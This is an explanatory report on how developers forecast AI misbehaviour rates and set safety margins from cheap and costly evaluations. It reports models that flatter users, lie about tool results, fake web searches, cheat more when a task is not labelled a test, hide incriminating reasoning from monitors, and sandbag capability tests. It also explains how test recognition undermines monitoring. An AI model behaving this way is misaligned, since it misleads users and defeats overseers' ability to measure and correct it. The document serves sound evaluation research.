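Reviews are expensive, so a developer needs to decide how many to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of cases to send to the costly grader:

share = √[(c/C) × E/(V − E)]

Here c is the cost of a cheap result, C is the cost of a review, V is the variance of the review results, and E is the average squared error in predicting a review result from the cheap one. If E is almost as large as V, the cheap grader doesn't help and every case should go to review.

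In the example, a change that passes the tests has a 58% chance of being acceptable, and one that fails has no chance. The variance in acceptability is therefore 0.228 overall (V) and averages 0.146 once the test result is known (E). If a review costs 100 times as much as producing and testing a change, the developer should send about 13% of changes to review. This gives the same precision as reviews alone for about 26% less money.

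The saving can be larger if the developer uses the costly grader on the cases where the cheap one is most likely to be wrong. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat those of another model, using about 40% of the budget that costly grading alone would have needed. However, the costly grader in that test was another AI model, which probably agreed with the cheap one more than people would. The saving was smaller when the team had to use the first 200 cases to learn where the cheap grader went wrong. It is also limited when results are simply pass or fail.

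An easier method is to divide the changes into groups by their automated result and review some from each. If the developer samples in proportion to group size, reviewing 60 passing and 40 failing changes from its 1,000, the standard error is about 3.9 points. That is as good as the best weighted correction, and the developer doesn't have to estimate a weight.

Reviewing only the passing changes would make the estimate more precise but could bias it. The maintainers accepted none of the failing changes, and using all 100 reviews on passing ones would lower the standard error to 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 points if both groups were reviewed in proportion. But OpenAI's audit shows that tests can reject good work. If 10% of the failing changes were acceptable, the true rate would be 39% and the estimate would be four points too low, with nothing in the data to reveal the error. Reviewing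 both groups in proportion would remove this bias. METR's main analysis also counted every failing change as unacceptable, which is why its small check of 27 problems matters.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such choices on data that people had already fully labelled, so they could compare each estimate with the right answer. The data covered three collections of human preferences between AI answers, and 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. Liu and colleagues sorted the cases into ten bands by automatic score and drew the same share from each. Without the bands, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data. With the bands, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

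Sampling more cases from the bands that the automatic scores marked as uncertain was riskier. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as half, but raised it by as much as 72% for others. In the worst case, the automatic grader rated the answers in its top band as almost certain to be supported by their evidence, so the method cut human reviews there from 25 to five. People judged only 77% of the answers in that band to be supported.

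A team can also use early reviews to decide where to place later ones. A cautious version of this method reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with using the automatic scores alone. But when the team pooled the early and later reviews, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A developer that based its guard band on those intervals would take more risk than it intended.

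## Forecasting how often a released model will misbehave

A few hundred reviews can show that maintainers would accept about a third of a model's code changes, but they show almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would fail in that way 10,000 times a day. A developer has to forecast the rate of such rare misbehaviour from tests in which it may never have appeared.

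### What a clean record rules out

The calculation used earlier for a run of correct clearances also works for a run of clean tests. If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the 95% upper bound on p after n independent tests without a failure comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A developer that runs n tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, where 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. For 10,000 tests, that bound is 0.03%, a rate that would produce about 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/n.

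The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real uses and that the grader notices every failure. Rewording the same 50 questions 10,000 times doesn't produce 10,000 independent tests. Safety tests tend to be harder than ordinary use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its challenging prompts don't represent average traffic. Passing every hard prompt is therefore stronger evidence of safety than 3/n suggests for the dangers the testers had in mind, but it is little evidence about dangers they didn't think of.

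### Extrapolating from near misses

The 3/n bound treats all passed tests alike, but some are closer to failure than others. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt it refused in testing might still produce a dangerous answer one time in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast how a model will behave on far more prompts than the researchers tested.

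They begin by estimating each test prompt's "elicitation probability" p, the chance that a fresh answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. If ψ_N is the score that only one prompt in N exceeds, the line is:

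ln(1/N) = aψ_N + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Extending the line to N gives ψ_N, the forecast score for the most dangerous of N prompts, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ_N)) converts that score back to a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in large samples. Such a line describes the upper tail of many distributions, but not all.

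On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In an invented example, the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds, which gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad answer from the most dangerous one |
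|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer that collected one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see no failures. But the probabilities of failure on those prompts still indicate that failures will occur after release.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that rarely refuses wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast how dangerous the worst of another 10,000 to 90,000 would be. They did this for two Claude models and their versions without assistant training.

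The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was off by an average of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The line-based forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands to bring the average up to 1.7. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

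The method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. If the same share of its large errors were underestimates, about one forecast in ten was too low by more than a factor of ten. A developer that multiplied each forecast by ten would still have underestimated the risk about that often.

The method did better on some related questions. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of six or seven for the share of prompts that would exceed a chosen elicitation probability, and about 20 for the chance of at least one bad output from up to 500,000 prompts. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the probability of getting at least one is 63%.

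Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't the same as the probability of useful help. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, probably because the probabilities were larger and left less room for error. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the most dangerous prompt failed more than half the time in the test but succeeded more than half the time in the larger set.

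All of these forecasts are for larger numbers of the same kind of prompt. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the prompts change, and real attackers change their prompts when an attack fails.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation addresses this problem by taking its prompts from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next answer. Another AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, then labels the new answers for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast rate for that misbehaviour. After the release, they apply the same labelling to the new model's real conversations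 and compare the two rates.

The study covered four models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, extremism and help with violent crime. The other nine include making up facts, lying about the results of tools, and "calculator hacking". This last behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

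The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results. They were not strictly made before release. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved its simulation after the model came out, and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the results. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers:

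| Kind of misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed | Observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
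| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will correlate strongly.

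To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools responded. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it believes was the main fault, a separate system for generating the answers.

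### What the 92% measures

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. These figures come from 13 comparisons, in which the simulation was correct 12 times and the standard tests seven times.

Each comparison is about whether one kind of forbidden content became more or less common from one model to the next. The standard tests are difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They exist for only nine of the 20 kinds, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the standard tests 16 times (59%).

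Three of the standard tests' six misses were ties. All three concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the standard tests, so the tests predicted no change. In the other ten comparisons, the standard tests predicted the right direction seven times and the simulation nine. The simulation still looks better, but 13 comparisons are too few to show by how much. It was right in 12 of them, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 64% to almost 100%.

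A forecast can also get the direction of a change right and its size badly wrong. In one of the 12 forecasts counted as successes, the simulated rate of extremist content roughly doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000, while the real rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0.

A stronger baseline for the simulation's rate forecasts was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation was closer than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but it was no better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better when rates changed a lot and worse when they hardly changed. Developers mainly need warning of large changes, so the simulation is still useful, but the previous model's rates are a good check on it.

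### Turning past errors into a margin

A record of forecasts and outcomes gives a developer what it needs to calculate a margin. For each past forecast, it divides the observed rate by the forecast rate. It then multiplies the next forecast by a high quantile q of those ratios:

upper bound = forecast × q

This is a guard band for quantities whose errors multiply instead of adding. A developer that will tolerate a rate of at most T should accept only forecasts up to T/q.

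Williams and colleagues published all 20 pairs for GPT-5.4, so q can be calculated. The median ratio is about 1.2, so the simulation tended to underestimate. The second-largest ratio is 3.5 and the largest is 21. By the counting rule of conformal prediction, these give upper bounds that hold about 90% and 95% of the time, respectively. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 therefore has an upper bound of 35 at 90% confidence and about 210 at 95%.

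The 95% margin depends entirely on the error for calculator hacking. If OpenAI left out that error because it has since repaired the simulation, the 95% multiplier would fall to 3.5, the largest of the remaining 19 ratios. The repair may well justify a smaller margin eventually, but a developer should wait until the repaired simulation has its own track record, because removing the worst error whenever it finds an explanation will always leave its margin too small.

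Another option is to assume that the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution, which gives a 95% multiplier of about 6. Under that assumption, an error as large as 21-fold should occur only about once in 500 forecasts. It occurred once in 20, so large errors are probably more common than the assumption implies.

The next table applies each multiplier to the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with an invented limit of 50 cases per 100,000 for every kind of misbehaviour. Six of the 20 kinds turned out to be above that limit.

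| Multiplier | Highest forecast accepted | Kinds cleared | False clearances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no margin) | 50 | 15 | 1 (harassment) | 0 |
| 3.5 | 14.3 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 21 | 2.4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

This test is too easy, because it checks the multipliers against the forecasts they came from. A fairer test applies them to the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The paper lists nine kinds of forbidden content for each model, which gives 18 cases. The observed rate was more than 3.5 times the forecast in two of them, or 11%, which is close to the 10% that a 90% bound should allow. A multiplier of 6 would have covered all 18.

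Both failures came from GPT-5.2, for which the simulation predicted far too little self-harm content and help with violent wrongdoing. Errors within one release probably share causes, as they do within a family of models. A developer would therefore be safer collecting ratios from several releases and checking how well a multiplier based on some releases covers the others.

Another way to forecast a model's misbehaviour is to assume that each kind will occur as often as it did in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the observed rates were at most about five times those forecast this way, compared with 21 times for the simulation, so this method would have needed a smaller multiplier to cover every kind. However, it can't predict new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking had no previous rate when it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the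 simulated answers would have revealed it before release.

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these chats with five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the resulting forecasts of misbehavior were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A regulator could therefore make its own forecasts with a margin of a factor of roughly 11, at least for ordinary chat with OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't check whether the same margin would work for other companies' models.

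### New uses, graders and tools

A multiplier from past releases is reliable only if the next release resembles them. People use a more capable model for things they never tried with the old one, so a sample of older conversations misses those uses. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Their sample also left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. Misbehavior rates drifted even without a new model, and often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations.

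The graders introduce a less visible error. Suppose a grader catches 80% of real cases and also wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless answers. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, the grader will report 16 + 10 = 26. If a new model halves the true rate, the reported rate falls only to 8 + 10 = 18. Because OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release, the forecast can match the observed rate while both are wrong. People could correct for this by reviewing a sample of answers, as with automated tests of code. They would easily find false flags, but would have to read about 25,000 unflagged answers to find each missed case.

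Graders detect some kinds of deception by reading the model's written reasoning, so they can miss deception if the way a model reasons changes. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra did better in other behavioural tests too, so much of the drop in flags probably reflects a real improvement, but some of it may come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

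Those programming tasks are also harder to replay than chats. An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, reading and changing files as it goes. If the new model takes a different step from the old one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Letting an untested model work on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent, so Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model trying to pick out the real recording then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the simulated recording was chosen only 11.6% of the time.

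Even a realistic simulation may not give an accurate forecast. In the replay of GPT-5.4's own programming tasks, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the paper gives forecasts but no observed rates, so there are no ratios between the two from which to calculate a margin for agents. The margin for chat may be far too small for agents, because when Sheahan and Carroll replayed public chats, the errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents were about 37 times as large as those for the others.

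### Harms too rare to have a record

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. If the model has a billion conversations a month, that failure will still happen about 100 times a month.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than confirming a known one. After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds and found none. The 3/n rule would put the rate of a single unseen kind below about 0.0004%. But the team assumed that its search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. These assumptions raise the bound to 0.0029%, or about 20/n. A kind of misbehaviour just under that bound would occur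 almost 300 times in 10 million conversations.

If a known kind of misbehaviour never appears in a replay, the developer can combine the two calculations. With 200,000 clean answers, 3/n gives 1.5 cases per 100,000. Multiplying by 3.5 for the difference between simulation and reality raises this to about 5 per 100,000, or about 500 cases in 10 million uses. A developer might accept that many cases of harassment, but probably not of instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

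Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rare failures by replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. If a developer replays one type of conversation 100 times as often as it occurs, it counts each failure there as a hundredth of a failure. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky. The method of Jones and colleagues could also be applied to replayed conversations, since it needs only small probabilities of failure, not actual failures. But they tested it on sets of up to a few hundred thousand prompts, and reaching billions would mean extrapolating thousands of times further than they could check.

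Neither approach supplies the observed rates needed to set a margin. The ratios for GPT-5.4 could be calculated because ChatGPT produced dozens or hundreds of cases of each kind within two weeks of use. No developer has a comparable record of a chatbot helping to cause a major disease outbreak, and none could wait to collect one. A developer could use the multiplier from harassment or made-up facts, but could not check whether a margin of 3.5, 21 or 1,000 was right.

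## When behaviour changes between testing and release

All the margins calculated so far use past gaps between cheap and costly tests to predict the next gap, which works only if the next gap comes from the same distribution. In the invented example with twelve models, a model at the 95% limit had a 5% chance of reaching the capability threshold. If a change in how people use models added 10 points to its result, that chance would rise to about 42%, and no one could have foreseen this from the twelve pairs.

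A model's behaviour can change after release because people use it differently. They may start asking a chatbot about problems that few of them discussed with it a year earlier, or form habits over months that a short trial can't show. A developer can test on recent conversations, but some uses appear only after release.

Tools and settings can change too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to reassess a model if a significant change means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. The framework's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding major features. A developer usually knows about these changes in advance and can test the version it plans to release, but it can't test the tools that customers add later.

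The hardest change to allow for is a change in the model's own behaviour. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, running more tests of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves during testing rather than how it will behave after release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful statements.

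OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version, and they seemed to like it. The company's expert testers also talk to each new model before release. Some said this one felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

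OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

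An A/B test is about as close to deployment as a test can be, because it involves real users and real conversations. This one failed because it recorded the wrong outcome. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to training, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval. The heart drugs in the CAST trial similarly improved a measurement without improving the outcome it stood for.

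OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI also observed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, which made sycophancy more dangerous.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or testers' impressions, and even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

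### How much weight to give expert testers

An invented example shows when a few experts' unease should outweigh many good test results. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behaviour problem that the automated tests and the A/B test don't measure. Those tests look good for 95% of sound updates and for 90% of updates with the problem. Experts say that something feels off about 60% of updates with the problem and 15% of sound ones. If the tests look good and the experts are uneasy, the odds of a problem are:

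(0.05/0.95) × (0.90/0.95) × (0.60/0.15) ≈ 0.20

This corresponds to a probability of about 17% that the update has the problem. The good test results alone would have lowered that probability only from 5% to 4.7%, because an update with the problem passes the tests almost as often as a sound one. Under the rule used earlier for guard bands, the developer should hold the update back if releasing a bad one is more than five times as harmful as delaying a sound one. More automated tests would not change this decision unless they measured the problem.

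If the experts felt uneasy about half of all sound updates, their unease would raise the probability to less than 6%, and the developer could reasonably ignore it. OpenAI's account isn't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth, because it describes one failure in hindsight and includes no figures on how often testers had disliked updates that turned out well. A developer could collect those figures by recording each tester's opinion before release and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

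The developer can also delay the update for more testing instead of releasing or abandoning it. Experts who think a model feels off can look for examples, and the team can turn those into a test. For GPT-4o, a short delay to do this would probably have been less disruptive than withdrawing the update. So a weak signal from a relevant test is often a good reason to run a better test, even when it's too weak to block a release by itself.

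### How well models recognise tests

OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o left out the behaviour that mattered. Even when a developer tests the right behaviour, evaluation awareness can make the result wrong, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would after release.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 records of AI models at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which updated the experiment with newer models and tests.

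Li and colleagues used 746 records and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The results can't be compared directly with Needham's because the records and questions were different. The measurements also have biases. For example, models judged real conversations involving Claude as less test-like than those involving other companies' models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found test recognition in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

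Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to recognise a test when asked as an upper bound on how often it notices one unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one on its own. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives a lower bound, because a model may notice a test without writing that down. They report that, by this second measure, awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

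### What models do when they recognise a test

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a margin only if it changes the model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, say that such recognition has already influenced the results of tests of models' conduct. Li and colleagues also cite several studies in which researchers altered the internal activity that represents a model's awareness of being tested, and this changed safety-relevant behaviour. These include tests that Anthropic described in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, these results are better evidence that it affects behaviour than a comparison of tests that a model did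 and didn't recognise.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an automated audit in which investigators examined the model's internal activity and an AI judge decided whether awareness of the test had affected what the model did. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit's records, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the LessWrong post from which these figures come, criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the audit's results for this effect. Anthropic still rated the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as low, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed.

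A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards, suggests that the effect can be large. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, but in 7% when the instructions also said that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

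A margin based on past gaps can fail, as these numbers show. A developer that had measured the effect on Fable 5.1 would have found cheating 1.08 times as common without the sentence labelling the test as with it. From Fable 5.2's 7% cheating rate in labelled tests, the developer would then have predicted about 7.5% without the label. The actual figure was 34%, almost five times the labelled rate. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The model may also have suspected a test even without the label, in which case its cheating rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

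A correction for one kind of behaviour may not work for another. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a study of ten models, mostly older or smaller ones, in which following a rule meant acting against a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. About a quarter of the variation in these differences depended on the combination of model and value, so a developer could not measure the effect for one value and assume it was the same for the others.

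Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Statements that the model was being tested appeared in its reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

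Success depended on what a model took the test to be for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, presumably because it treated the warnings as a trick. The researchers caution that their tests matched real cases only approximately and that they studied only six models. Still, a developer that assumed models always behave better in tests would have widened its safety margin here, even though the models already did worse in the test than in real cases.

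### Correcting a failure rate for recognition

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test episodes, and the model misbehaves in 10 of them. The overall failure rate is 1%. Reviewers then find that the model recognised 600 of the episodes as tests, and that all 10 failures are among the other 400. If recognition made no difference, the chance that all ten failures would fall among those 400 is about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000. The developer should therefore estimate the failure rate in real use from the 400:

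10/400 = 2.5%

The correction also leaves less data. With 10 failures in 400 episodes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.2%, compared with 1.7% for 10 failures in 1,000. A developer whose limit is 2% would wrongly clear this model if it used the uncorrected figures.

Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test, which can slightly lower the corrected failure rate. If this model did so in 10% of real cases and behaved well in all of those cases, its failure rate in use would be 0.9 × 2.5%, or 2.25%.

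All of this depends on counting the recognised tests correctly. Reviewers who rely on the model's written reasoning will miss the cases in which it recognised the test without saying so. Those cases will be among the 400 and make the failure rate look lower than it is. The next table assumes that the model never fails when it recognises a test.

| Share of recognised tests that reviewers miss | Tests really unrecognised | Failure rate |
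|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 333 | 3% |
| 25% | 200 | 5% |
| One third | 100 | 10% |

A developer could get a range by also asking the model directly which episodes were tests. If it picked out 800, the number it had actually recognised would probably be between 600 and 800, and the failure rate between 2.5% and 5%. But a direct question can lead a model to label episodes as tests when it hadn't recognised them as tests, and a deceptive model might give false answers.

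The 400 episodes may also contain a different mix of tasks from real use. Needham's results suggest that models recognise agent tasks more easily than chats, so few agent tasks will be left among the unrecognised episodes. Suppose the 400 consist of 360 chats with 4 failures (1.1%) and 40 agent tasks with 6 (15%). If agent tasks make up 30% of real use, the overall failure rate is 0.7 × 1.1% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 5.3%. If they make up 2%, it is about 1.4%. The developer should calculate the two rates separately, although with only 40 agent tasks, the 95% upper bound on the agent-task rate is about 27%.

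The method works poorly when a model recognises nearly every test. Suppose it recognises 990 of 1,000 episodes as tests and fails in none. If recognition doesn't affect its behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If it does, only the 10 unrecognised episodes count, and the bound is 26%. To get 400 unrecognised episodes from such a model, the developer would need 40,000 tests.

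The developer can conclude very little from the data without an assumption about how the model would have behaved in the recognised tests if it had not recognised them as tests. In the original example, it could have failed all 600, which would put the failure rate at 61%. The developer needs either a way to make the recognised tests informative or evidence from outside them.

### Upper bounds on deliberate underperformance

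A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities may also underperform on purpose (sandbag). This is more serious than ordinary under-elicitation because better prompts and tools might not help. When OpenAI can't find a way around sandbagging, its framework suggests using a conservative upper bound on the model's score.

The framework gives no method for calculating that bound. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and the developer's limit is 60. Reviewers find signs of deliberate failure in 30 of the unsolved tasks. Counting those 30 as solved gives an upper bound of 70, so the developer should treat the model as over the limit.

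This protects the developer only against sandbagging that the reviewers can detect, and OpenAI's monitors did not always catch sandbagging in GPT-6 Astra. If none of the 60 failures can be trusted, the only safe bound is 100, and every model exceeds the limit. The test is then useless, and the developer is in effect applying the cannot-rule-out rule to all its models.

Ailabwatch points out in its critique of OpenAI's framework that tests of dangerous abilities give a lower bound on what a model can do, while a release decision needs an upper bound. A developer can narrow the range with evidence that the model can't easily control during the test, such as its performance on useful work for the company or the trend across the developer's earlier models. METR relied partly on the trend when cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's results unusable. Such evidence still requires extrapolation, and a model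 that improved unusually fast at one dangerous skill could exceed the bound.

### More realistic tests

If a model can't distinguish a test from real use, the developer doesn't need to adjust the results for test recognition. Replaying real conversations, as in Deployment Simulation, is one way to make tests more realistic. But OpenAI warned in December 2026 that a model may detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, according to Infobae. Each generation of models has been better at detecting such clues, so a test that one model can't distinguish from real use may be recognisable to the next. If a developer keeps using the same test, scores may therefore improve partly because newer models are better at recognising it.

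Developers can also build tests from past failures. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. The company wanted the tests to match the kind and length of work the model would do in practice. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Setting a safety margin requires this kind of comparison between a cheap test and a costly one, although OpenAI's evidence comes from its own models and the tests cover failures that had already happened.

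Realistic tests can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, describes a request for a cybersecurity benchmark built from serious, unpublished security flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about the flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Some testers told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. With less time, they will probably rely more on existing tests, which models may recognise more easily.

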